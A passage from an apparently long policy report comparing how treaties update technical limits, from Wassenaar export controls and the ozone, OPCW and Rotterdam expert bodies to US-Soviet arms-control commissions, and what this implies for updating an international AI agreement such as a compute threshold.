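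The EU wanted a uniform list, but the Commission maintained that it had no legal authority to create EU-wide controls independently of the international export control groups, except on cybersurveillance. The EU is not itself a member of the Arrangement, although most of its member states are. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission called for uniform controls on the blocked items. That May, ministers backed further work on controls that governments had agreed to but Russia had kept off the list, as Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported.

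The Commission found a solution in Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows it to update the list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members" of the export control groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, including as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In its memorandum to the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the Commission stated that its powers covered such commitments even though the Arrangement had not yet added the items to its list. This is a generous reading of the article because it counts a promise by some members of a consensus group as a commitment within the group.

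The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect on 15 November. The last step was fairly quick, taking 176 days from the member states' declaration, but almost 22 months had passed since the white paper and more than three years since the invasion.

The UK brought in similar entries on 16 December 2025. The EU used the same method again in its 2026 update, so what began as an emergency measure has become part of the yearly update. The 2026 update combined the changes agreed at the Arrangement in 2025 with further commitments by EU member states. Its additions included equipment for cleaning silicon wafers and for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips.

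### Rescue or split

There is a good case that these measures rescued the system. The vetoed controls are law across the EU and the UK, and the Arrangement still handles routine changes. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, found that states were increasingly acting unilaterally or through alternative frameworks, but that nobody had made significant efforts to dismantle the existing instruments. Russia's absence also matters little for some blocked items. A control on advanced chipmaking equipment, for example, depends on the few countries that make it, such as the Netherlands and Japan, and Russia is not an important supplier.

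The opposing argument is that the common list no longer matches what its members control. Apart from Russia, 15 members are outside the EU, and each has to decide whether to copy the new entries. If their wording differs, a company may need a licence in one country for a product that a competitor elsewhere can export without one. The European Parliament's researchers also reported the Commission's concern about "forum shopping" within the EU, in which a company moves an item to a member state that does not control it and exports it from there.

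The 2025 regulation reduced this risk for the items it covers, but did not eliminate national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a new compilation from July 2026. EU law allows a member state to require a licence for an item on another member state's list, but does not oblige it to. The EU's solution also seems to depend on all 27 governments accepting the extra commitments, so it may have replaced Russia's veto with one for each member state.

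The parallel lists seem more like a rescue of the Arrangement than a split, at least for technologies with few suppliers. Without the EU's regulation, there would probably have been more national lists, since Russia showed no sign of giving way. Members were also already applying the Wassenaar lists differently before 2022, as with the intrusion software controls. The split could still become more serious if governments put all their effort into the parallel lists and stopped bringing proposals to the Arrangement.

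A more radical option is to form a new group without Russia, since removing Russia from the Arrangement would presumably require consensus, which Russia could block. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control group of allied countries that produce advanced technology. Such a group could agree on controls aimed at particular countries, including China. The Arrangement was not set up to do this.

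Commercial interests, as well as Russia, can be an obstacle to agreement. In October 2023 the United States unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations of chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, although the Netherlands had cooperated on earlier restrictions. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, still urged the United States to rally its partners to keep such equipment from China. A smaller group that kept the consensus rule would give a veto to each country whose companies stood to lose sales.

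The Arrangement's members were due to meet in Vienna in December 2026 and mark its thirtieth anniversary. No results had appeared by 5 December.

The workaround would be much less useful for an AI agreement between rivals. Countries that refuse to export a technology can make it harder to obtain even if Russia does not join them. But if an agreement is meant to limit AI training in both the United States and China, and one of them vetoes a tighter limit, the other cannot achieve that purpose by adopting the limit alone. It would restrain only its own developers, which most governments would be very reluctant to do.

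## How expert bodies start and shape updates

Governments that disagree about a limit may still agree on the facts behind it. Most of the treaties described so far give a technical body some part in establishing those facts, but the power of these bodies varies widely.

| Power of the body | Example | What governments still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advise when asked | The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board | Whether to propose a change and whether to adopt it |
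| Assess on a fixed schedule | The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels | Whether to respond to the assessment, and how |
| Recommend a specific change | The World Health Organization's drug-dependence committee; the Rotterdam Convention's Chemical Review Committee | Whether to adopt the recommendation |
| Decide provisionally | No scientific body in these treaties | Whether to confirm or reverse the decision |

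Some bodies have more than one of these powers. The OPCW's board also writes a report for the conference that reviews the Chemical Weapons Convention about every five years. The ozone treaty's technology panel makes assessments and also recommends exemptions.

An expert body with provisional powers could put a new limit into force at once, and governments would confirm or cancel it later. The nearest equivalents in aviation and under the test-ban treaty are councils whose decisions stand unless enough governments object, but both councils consist of states. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency after consulting experts, without a vote by governments. But the recommendations that follow are not binding and expire after three months unless the WHO renews them.

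### The ozone panels and methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol has three assessment panels, which cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They contribute to the treaty's reviews every four years, so the parties receive new evidence even if no government asks for it. The technology panel also reports every year, with help from committees that specialise in particular uses of the controlled chemicals.

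In 2004 the committee on the fumigant methyl bromide had 39 members, 27 from industrialised countries and 12 from developing ones, according to *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), a background note from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The members included government researchers, regulators, academics and fumigators. Governments nominated some of them, and the committee and the technology panel looked for others to fill gaps in expertise. Eleven of the 39 had served for ten years or more.

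The panels need people from industry, who often know best whether a substitute works. Industry representatives were most of the members of the protocol's expert panels on CFCs, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010). The biggest CFC producers stood to profit from substitutes, but the makers of methyl bromide and the American strawberry and tomato farmers who used it expected to lose money from a ban.

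The 2005 phase-out of methyl bromide in industrialised countries exempted "critical uses". The test for exemption was looser than the one for CFCs. An exempted use of CFCs had to be necessary for the functioning of society, whereas a use of methyl bromide could qualify if the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

Governments had to nominate critical uses by 31 January each year. The committee evaluated each nomination and asked for any missing information, and the technology panel reviewed the results. The panel could recommend a nomination, report that it was unable to recommend it, or report that it was unable to assess it. The parties then made the final decision.

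For 2005, governments requested exemptions for about 14,000 tons, almost 70 percent of it for the United States, according to the campaign group PANNA. In 2003, the United States threatened to leave the treaty, and the parties failed to agree on the exemptions in November. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2004) describes the compromise they reached in March 2004, which set two caps. *A Step Backwards for the Ozone Layer* (Leahy 2004) reports that the exemptions allowed use of up to 35 percent of the 1991 level, but that anything above 30 percent had to come from existing stocks. Earlier cuts had lowered use to 30 percent, so the compromise allowed an increase in the year the phase-out was due.

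At the same meeting, the parties ordered a review of the committee's membership, its rules on conflicts of interest and the transparency of its work. Members already had to declare their interests, and they had to stay out of all discussion of a nomination if they had helped to prepare it or had a financial or professional stake in the result. But the committee's co-chairs kept the declarations, and most members from industrialised countries depended on their governments or employers to pay for their attendance.

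Gareau argues that experts disagreed about the alternatives to methyl bromide because of links to the industry that made it. That may well be true, but the exemptions are not clear evidence that industry had captured the committee. Governments wrote the economic test, submitted the requests, and made the final decision under pressure from the United States. A committee with no industry members would still have had to judge how much a strawberry grower could lose before an alternative stopped being feasible.

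### The OPCW's board and its AI report

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has less formal influence over updates. It advises the Director-General, who cannot propose changes to the schedules. The board's 2018 advice on Novichoks therefore could not start the listing procedure.

In April 2025 the board recommended workshops on the chemicals that the parties had added to the schedules in 2019 and on the science behind possible further changes, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). The board noted that scientists had published more about these chemicals since then, and wanted to compile this work to find out what was still unknown.

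The board can also suggest new subjects. On its recommendation, the Director-General set up a working group on AI for 2025, with 15 members from 14 states. The group published its findings in March 2026 as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The report warns that thousands of possible chemicals resemble known chemical weapons and may be similarly lethal, but fall outside current controls. AI can make such chemicals easier to find. In one study, researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons.

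AI can help make a molecule as well as design it. Some tools work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients, and could identify a way to make a listed agent from unlisted ingredients. A government that monitored only listed ingredients would miss this. Companies also run laboratories where customers submit instructions online and robots carry out the experiments, so customers need not buy the chemicals or equipment that authorities usually watch for.

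The experts described the immediate danger somewhat differently during 2025. In April the group's chair told the board that a language model could generate a route to a chemical and automated equipment could then make it, with no human involved. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), the members studying the question agreed in September that making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, which limited the immediate risk of misuse. Both statements can be true if the automated process works only for simpler or safer chemicals. But the September judgement is now more than a year old, and the group concluded that no single assessment could remain sufficient for long.

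None of the group's 16 recommendations calls for a change to the schedules. This seems sensible, since AI can propose new chemicals far faster than states can list them. The group wants the OPCW to explore using similar AI tools to map chemicals similar to known agents and to look for synthesis routes that use unlisted ingredients. AI can also predict what reading a chemical would give on a detection instrument, even if nobody has ever made it, which might let inspectors recognise a new agent the first time someone used it. The map would also be useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to guard it.

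The group also recommended keeping a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that do not check who their users are. A separate list would describe signs of misuse, such as unusual query patterns. But the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it would have to persuade companies to act or rely on governments to make them.

### Cannabis and asbestos

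The WHO's drug-dependence committee and the Rotterdam Convention's Chemical Review Committee have more power than the OPCW's board because they recommend specific changes that states must then decide on. States vote on the WHO committee's recommendations and decide on the Chemical Review Committee's by consensus.

The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs listed cannabis in both Schedule I and Schedule IV, its most restrictive category. After the WHO committee reviewed the evidence, the WHO sent eight recommendations to the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs in January 2019. The commission, which has 53 member states, postponed its decision that March. Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation Removing Cannabis from List* attributes the delay partly to objections from governments, including the United States, which later voted for the change.

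On 2 December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV, according to *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), a statement by the UN's drugs office (UNODC). Both stayed in Schedule I, and the commission did not follow the other recommendations. Under majority voting, states can still reject expert advice, but a large minority cannot block a recommendation the majority supports.

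The Rotterdam Convention's committee has had much less success with chrysotile, or white asbestos, which builders still use in pipes and roofing. Listing chrysotile would require exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, under a procedure called prior informed consent, but would not ban it. The parties agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, but they have never reached the consensus needed to list it.

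The countries opposing the listing of chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention have changed over time. Insurance Journal (2011) names Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam among those that had problems with the listing that year. After the parties failed to agree again in 2017, the American academic Arthur Frank called the result "the tyranny of the minority", quoted in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. By 2023 the opponents were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, according to *UN Convention Defiled*, an article by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen. Canada and Ukraine were no longer among them, but the remaining opponents were enough to block the listing.

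In May 2025 six of the Rotterdam Convention's 167 parties opposed listing chrysotile, and the parties postponed the decision to their next meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) shows that the parties adopted only two of the ten recommended listings before them. Chrysotile would almost certainly have been listed years ago under the drug commission's voting rule, and cannabis would still be in Schedule IV if the commission had used the Rotterdam rule.

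The need for consensus sometimes delays a listing rather than blocking it permanently. In 2017, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed that the pesticide carbosulfan met the criteria, but they could not agree to list it then or at their next three meetings. They did not act on the committee's advice until May 2025, eight years later, when they agreed to the listing. It entered into force for all parties within six months, on 22 October.

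The pesticide chlorpyrifos offers a closer comparison of decision rules. At a two-week meeting in Geneva in May 2025, governments agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, with many temporary exemptions, but could not agree on the much milder Rotterdam Convention listing. The Stockholm rules allow a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, which may have made opponents more willing to compromise. But the voting rule may explain only part of the difference, because the two treaties have different members and the Stockholm Convention also let governments negotiate exemptions and refuse to be bound by new listings.

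Consensus also affects how governments argue about the evidence. Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala and Iran disputed that the fungicide iprodione met the listing criteria. But a draft meeting report of the Rotterdam Convention (2025) shows that opponents were mainly worried about economic issues, such as food security and the lack of alternatives. One delegate said iprodione was the only product approved in his country to treat several major plant diseases. These concerns may be reasonable, but they are not evidence that the committee misapplied its criteria.

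Some of the opposition comes from how others use the list. Brazil complained that private certification schemes treated a listing as grounds for an automatic ban, which could hurt exporters. Other delegates cited a study that found no conclusive evidence of effects on pesticide prices or trade. If Brazil is right about the certification schemes, changing them might remove its objection, but better scientific evidence would not.

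In 2023, supporters of the blocked listings tried to get around the veto with a new annex that would have applied the consent procedure to these chemicals in the countries that ratified it. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority because it was an amendment, and it narrowly failed.

### What delegation can gain

Giving experts more power can save time at the start of an update. The seven months between the Salisbury attack and the first formal proposal would probably have been shorter if the OPCW's board or Director-General had been able to propose a listing.

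But much of the delay often comes after the experts have finished. The WHO's cannabis review began on 2 December 2016, according to *CND monitor* (2022), so the WHO took almost 26 months to make its recommendations and the commission took another 22 to vote on them. The Rotterdam committee had finished reviewing chrysotile by 2006. A stronger right of proposal would therefore help most under a treaty that does not let a few states block a decision.

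Expert bodies can also give governments a common set of facts. In 2025 the chair of the Rotterdam committee, Noluzuko Gwayi, said its information was especially useful to developing countries, many of which could not carry out full risk assessments themselves. Although chrysotile has not been listed, the parties have formally accepted that it meets the criteria, and an importing government can rely on that finding when it makes its own rules.

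A shared assessment may also reduce suspicion between rivals. The European Union and the United States paid for the OPCW's AI group, China hosted one of its three main meetings, and its members reached consensus on all the recommendations. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the recommendations would not bind any state to a new limit. Experts from rival countries might find it much harder to agree if their advice could stop one government's project but not another's.

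### What experts depend on

Experts can only assess the information they have, and the states they advise often control it. The OPCW's board could do little about Novichoks in 2011 without reliable data. The ozone treaty's technology panel had a related problem with confidential information in requests for methyl bromide. In 2004 it suggested that when it could not write a report without revealing such information, the government concerned could either waive confidentiality or have the panel report without the information. This would protect trade secrets, but a government could also weaken an unwelcome finding by refusing to release the evidence for it. A body that assessed AI systems would need similar rules, because developers hold much of the important information about their models.

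Governments can also weaken an expert body through its membership and budget. In May 2025, when the Basel Convention on hazardous waste met alongside the other two treaties, two parties blocked the Central and Eastern European nominations to one of its bodies. The regional group then held a vote, but Russia objected that the group had never agreed to decide by vote. The dispute spread to all three treaties, and since the meetings lacked a quorum, the region's nominations to their expert bodies did not go through. Gwayi reported that funding cuts had reduced training for the Rotterdam committee. Gwayi also reported that the committee had fewer meeting days, although it needed five per meeting to work effectively and start clearing its backlog. At its next meeting it was due to consider 24 new notifications on ten chemicals, in addition to those left over from earlier meetings.

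Paying experts from a common fund would make them less dependent on employers, and publishing their declarations of interest would make conflicts easier to spot. A treaty would still need people who know the industry. If it excluded everyone with industry links, its experts might not know whether a substitute worked. Recusing experts from particular decisions seems a better compromise, although it does little when a whole profession depends on the same companies.

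The hardest objection to delegation is that experts may make political choices presented as technical ones. Experts assessing methyl bromide exemptions had to judge whether alternatives were "economically feasible", which required a view on how much farmers should pay to protect the ozone layer. The OPCW's AI group tried to avoid this problem by limiting its task. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the group's findings, Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe its analysis as purely scientific and technical and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the states.

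That division is useful but hard to maintain once a body has to recommend a number. For a compute threshold, experts could estimate what models trained with a given amount of computation can do, and how likely a threshold is to leave out dangerous models. A lower threshold would cover more dangerous models but also restrict more harmless ones. Governments would have to tell the experts how to weigh missing dangerous models against restricting harmless ones, or the experts would in effect make that choice for them.

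## Joint commissions between rival powers in arms treaties

Rival powers may be unwilling to let a shared panel of experts influence limits on their armed forces. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) instead updated the details of their nuclear arms treaties through joint commissions, where their officials met in private. The commissions decided by consensus, so they could act as soon as both governments agreed, but either one could block any change.

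### Private talks in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972, mainly to carry out the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement on the missiles themselves. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commission met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. It could agree on procedures for dismantling weapons and discuss doubts about compliance. It could also consider amendments, but could not adopt them.

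The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, defended this rule at a secret hearing, later released as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal argued that privacy let the two sides clear up questions about a suspicious activity before outsiders concluded that one of them had broken the treaty.

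The commission dealt with many practical problems this way. In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers, which it was replacing with new ones on submarines. It admitted this before the United States raised it. It promised to finish by 1 June and not to start sea trials of any more submarines with the new launchers until then, and it kept both promises.

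Some disputes were more sensitive. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing ordinary air defences "in an ABM mode", which broadly meant using them against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a Soviet air defence radar was tracking such missiles during tests. When the United States raised the matter, Soviet officials denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet Union complained in turn that American shelters over missile silos hid the silos from satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters were only for protection from the weather, but cut their size by almost half. It stopped using them in 1979, during negotiations on a new treaty.

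The commission did not settle a dispute over missile size. The interim agreement banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the Soviet Union had refused to define "heavy". When it deployed a larger missile, the SS-19, the United States objected in the commission in 1975. The commissioners set the question aside, and the next treaty, SALT II, defined "heavy" by weight.

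### What counts as a substantive change

In 2010 the American and Russian presidents signed New START, a treaty on strategic arms. Among other limits, it allowed each country up to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also created a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Article XV provided two ways to change the treaty. Amendments had to be ratified, as the treaty itself had been. But the commission could agree on changes to the Protocol, a long attachment containing definitions and inspection rules, without ratification if the changes did "not affect substantive rights or obligations".

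The treaty did not define "substantive". The main limits were in the treaty's articles, so the commission could not change them. But the Protocol defined terms that those limits depended on. For example, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, and the Protocol defined "heavy bomber". If a new definition had excluded 20 of a country's bombers, that country could have put 20 more warheads on its missiles without exceeding the limit of 1,550. Such a change would surely have been substantive, even though it altered only a definition in the Protocol.

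New START had no council like the test-ban treaty's to judge which changes were minor, so the two parties had to decide for themselves. Since each had a veto, neither could treat a major change as minor without the other's consent. The distinction mattered more to the two legislatures, because it limited what their governments could agree to without ratification.

The commission concluded eight agreements between 2012 and 2017. The first, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012), covered equipment for playing back data from missile flights. Three later agreements used the Article XV power:

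- In October 2015 the commission changed the timing of a yearly discussion about missile flight data.
- In April 2017 it revised the list of American radiation detectors for inspections and let each side seal the cases that held them. Any detector that could measure anything except neutrons had to leave the inspected country, presumably because other readings might reveal secrets of warhead design.
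- In October 2017 it moved the cut-off date for a routine exchange of data from 28 February 2018 to 5 February, the day the treaty's main limits took effect.

The other agreements added procedural detail. One from 2014 dealt with inspections of American submarine missiles, during which the United States hid the warheads under a cover. To show Russian inspectors that the cover was in the same position as in an earlier demonstration, American staff twice measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor while the inspectors watched. The average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure (23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the cover).

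All eight agreements took effect on the day the commissioners signed them. Most of the other treaties described so far allow months before a decision takes effect.

### When one side stops attending

The commission could not work without both governments. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear sites. The two sides planned to discuss this at a commission session in Cairo that November, but Russia canceled it a day before, citing a decision "at the political level", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The Protocol required a session within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to reschedule.

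In early 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of New START, and in February President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty had no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* points out. Russia continued to stay away from the commission and stopped sending notifications about its nuclear forces, according to Ukrinform's *US says Russia's suspension of New START Treaty invalid*.

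The suspension also left older disputes unresolved. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) mentions Russian complaints about how the United States had converted some of its weapons, and American questions about new kinds of Russian weapons. Under New START, either side could raise a new kind of weapon in the treaty's commission, but the other did not have to agree on how to treat it.

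New START expired on 5 February 2026, fifteen years after it entered into force. The commission ended with it, along with seven of the eight agreements, which were to last only as long as the treaty. The eighth, on the data exchange, had already served its purpose.

### The line between two kinds of missile defence

In the 1990s the older commission attempted a much harder update. The ABM Treaty limited each side to one site, with up to 100 interceptors, for defence against long-range (strategic) missiles. It did not limit theatre defences, which protect troops or a region from shorter-range missiles, but it barred both sides from giving them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles". The treaty did not define a strategic missile.

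This gap became a problem as missiles changed. In 1972 the two sides had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s they had retired such missiles, while some theatre missiles had much longer ranges, such as China's CSS-2 at 3,500 kilometres. Under the old standard, a defence against the CSS-2 might have counted as a strategic defence.

The United States opened talks in the commission in 1993, and the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the proposals that followed. The United States proposed that an interceptor should count as strategic only if tests showed that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second, because the CSS-2 reportedly reached about that speed and modern strategic missiles at least 7 kilometres per second.

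Russia wanted a limit of 3 kilometres per second for both the target and the interceptor. It also objected to relying on tests, because an American system might be able to stop Russian missiles even if the United States had never tested it against such a target.

These speeds determined which American programmes could continue. The army's THAAD interceptor had a speed of about 2.8 kilometres per second, just under Russia's proposed limit. Two options for the navy's wide-area defence had speeds of 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second, so the limit would have ruled them out. Russia feared that such advanced systems could weaken its nuclear deterrent.

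| Issue | First US proposal | Russian proposals | Agreed in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed in tests | Up to 5 km/s | Up to 3 km/s at first, later 5 km/s | Up to 5 km/s |
| Target range in tests | No limit | Up to 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km |
| Interceptor speed | No limit | Up to 3 km/s | No limit, but different rules above 3 km/s |
| Number and location of theatre defences | No limit | Limits linked to the threat | General principles only |
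| Theatre interceptors in space | No ban | Ban | Ban |

By November 1995 the two sides had agreed on the slower interceptors but not on the faster ones. The deadlock lasted until March 1997, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki and set the main terms themselves, which the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997) reproduce. The commissioners signed the final documents on 26 September 1997, about four years after the talks began.

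Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a theatre missile defence system complied with the ABM Treaty if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and its test targets stayed within agreed limits on speed and range. The commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) set the same target limits for systems with faster interceptors but did not declare those systems compliant. Each country had to judge whether its own faster systems complied, and the others could raise concerns in the commission.

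THAAD was therefore clearly legal. The American government judged that the navy's system, with an interceptor speed just under 4.5 kilometres per second, was also legal. Some Russian observers believed that the United States needed Russia's agreement before deploying such a system, but the Clinton administration denied this. The commission had left much of this harder question open to later argument.

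Some arms control experts objected that a system able to hit targets moving at 5 kilometres per second would also have significant capability against strategic missiles travelling at 7. Graybeal had warned in 1979 that a precise definition of testing "in an ABM mode" could lead the other side to design around it. American supporters of missile defence worried instead that their government would weaken its own systems to avoid arguments with Russia.

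### Why the 1997 statements never took effect

The Clinton administration at first said the talks were clarifying the ABM Treaty, so the result would not need the Senate's approval. But a law Congress had passed for the 1995 budget year required the Senate's consent before any substantive change to the treaty could bind the United States. In 1996 the administration conceded that the new line was a substantive change. It then argued that Congress had already approved the line by using the same target speed and range in a later defence law. Many members of Congress rejected this, partly because the figures were only one part of the deal. In March 1997 the administration agreed to submit the statements to the Senate.

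A similar dispute arose over a memorandum that made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. The two agreed statements could enter into force only together with this memorandum. The administration considered it a minor change because the four countries would share the single site and the 100 interceptors. Opponents replied that it added parties and redefined the territory the treaty covered. The Senate forced the administration to submit the memorandum for approval by making this a condition of approving changes to a different treaty, on conventional forces in Europe.

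The argument over whether the Senate should vote was partly about what the Constitution lets a president agree to alone, and some supporters of the ABM Treaty also wanted a vote. But many of those demanding one opposed the treaty and hoped to use the debate against it.

Clinton planned to submit the 1997 agreements to the Senate after Russia's parliament approved START II, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. The parliament approved START II in 2000, but made its entry into force conditional on American ratification of the 1997 agreements, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. Russia also approved the 1997 agreements, according to the Arms Control Association. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Clinton never submitted them, partly because he feared the Senate would reject them. The Bush administration considered the ABM Treaty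 out of date and withdrew from it in 2002.

### How far the lesson holds

These cases suggest that joint commissions handle inspection details well but struggle when a technical limit determines which side gains militarily. Both sides benefited from reliable radiation detectors. But a low speed limit for interceptors would have ended American programmes, while a high limit or none worried Russia. The disputes over the SS-19 and a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk fit the same pattern. The United States regarded the radar as a violation of the ABM Treaty and was still seeking its removal in 1988, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *National Security Decision Directive 313*.

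The best counter-example is from 1978, when the commission agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode". The agreed statement was still classified in 2000, but *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) set out some related rules for radars. The rules measured a radar's strength by multiplying its average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres. A phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, could stand only at an agreed ABM test range if it served only as test equipment and scored more than 3 million. Such a radar with a power of 100,000 watts and an antenna of 40 square metres would score 4 million, so this limit would apply. With an antenna half the size, it would score 2 million and could stand anywhere if it did not take measurements of strategic missiles.

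This technical line mattered militarily, because a nationwide missile defence would need powerful radars that took years to build. Yet both sides applied the rules from the day the commissioners initialled them. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), they went further and agreed not to operate air defences at a test range while strategic missiles were being launched towards it or ABM interceptors from it. They could do so only if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly, and the side concerned had to report this within 30 days. This agreement also applied from the day it was signed.

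The figure of 3 million was already in a statement that accompanied the 1972 treaty, so the commissioners did not have to negotiate a new number. The rules also applied to equipment that both sides used, and neither side seems to have had to cancel a major programme. The lesson is therefore narrower: a commission can apparently set a military limit when the limit closes a loophole in an existing agreement and affects both sides about equally. The 1997 limit was harder to set because it required new numbers and mainly affected one side's programmes.

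Domestic politics may also explain part of the difference. The negotiators reached an agreement in 1997, though they needed their presidents' help, and it then failed to win approval at home. The 1978 definition was secret, so opponents had little to campaign against. These explanations are hard to separate because there are so few cases and the commissions did much of their work in private. The collapse of New START's commission shows that even inspection details can become impossible to settle once one government no longer wants to cooperate.

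A joint commission for AI, such as one between the United States and China, could probably update reporting forms or the list of equipment that inspectors may use. A compute threshold would be more like the limit on interceptor speed. If one country was planning a 10²⁷ FLOP training run and the other a 10²⁶ FLOP run, a threshold between the two would stop only the first. The two governments might do better to set the threshold, or a schedule of future thresholds, themselves and let the commission work out how to measure training runs. They would still need to limit the commission's power over measurement, because a new way of counting FLOP could move a model across the threshold, much as a new definition of a heavy bomber would have changed New START's warhead totals.

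## What faster updating costs a state in sovereignty

The United States and Russia gave up little control to their joint commissions, because each government could block any change. Most faster procedures remove that veto, so a state loses some sovereignty because a rule can bind it without its individual approval.

### Three kinds of loss

States that agree to such a procedure are delegating authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines international delegation as two or more states giving an international body authority to decide or act. The body can be a court, a secretariat or a meeting of all the parties. Members of the ozone treaty therefore delegate to each other when they let a two-thirds vote change their limits. The paper classifies the power to change annexes as regulatory delegation and distinguishes it from the rarer power to amend a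 treaty's main text.

Bradley and Kelley also quote a 2000 article by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal on how widely sovereignty costs vary. A state may get a worse result than it wanted on one issue, lose authority over a whole subject, or even lose authority over matters that define it as a state. Bradley and Kelley find the term "sovereignty cost" somewhat misleading, because only sovereign states can make binding agreements in the first place. Delegation can also give a state more control over problems that cross its borders, such as damage to the ozone layer, which no country could have prevented alone. These are good reasons to count the benefits too, but a state that delegates still gives up some authority.

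*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) finds some form of delegation in almost half of all international agreements, most often for settling disputes. States are far more reluctant to let others make new rules for them. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) describes such delegations as strikingly rare and modest, and Bélanger and Morin's survey of environmental treaties suggests the same.

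The most obvious loss is having to follow a rule the state voted against. Its size depends on what the state would otherwise have done. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic, which accept the same restrictions on nuclear weapons under international inspection. The Dominican Republic gives up almost nothing by accepting them, because it has neither the means nor the wish to build such weapons. Most countries would similarly give up very little by accepting a limit on training AI models, but a few would give up a great deal.

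A parliament can lose control even when its government wins the vote. If ministers support an update that their parliament would have rejected, the government may obtain through the agreement a rule it could not pass at home.

Third, a state becomes less certain of its future obligations, even if it has never lost a vote. Its companies may have to decide now whether to build a factory or a data centre without knowing what the agreement will require in ten years. Governments may respond by demanding weaker terms at the start. A precise mandate reduces this problem. The ozone treaty's members know that a vote can change only the controls on listed chemicals, whereas the UN Security Council can act on anything it considers a threat to peace.

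### A simple model of the cost

A state that loses a vote can comply, opt out if the treaty allows it, or leave. It will presumably choose whichever costs least. The expected cost of an update is therefore

chance of losing the vote × the smallest of the costs of complying, opting out and leaving

The state can compare this loss of sovereignty with the disadvantages of living under out-of-date terms, as it would if updates required ratification.

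Suppose an agreement limits a dangerous technology. A leading state has most of the industry and a lagging state has very little. All the numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | Leading state | Lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a vote | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of complying after losing | 50 | 5 |
| Cost of opting out | 30 | 10 |
| Cost of leaving | 80 | 40 |
| Average cost of out-of-date terms, per update | 8 | 8 |

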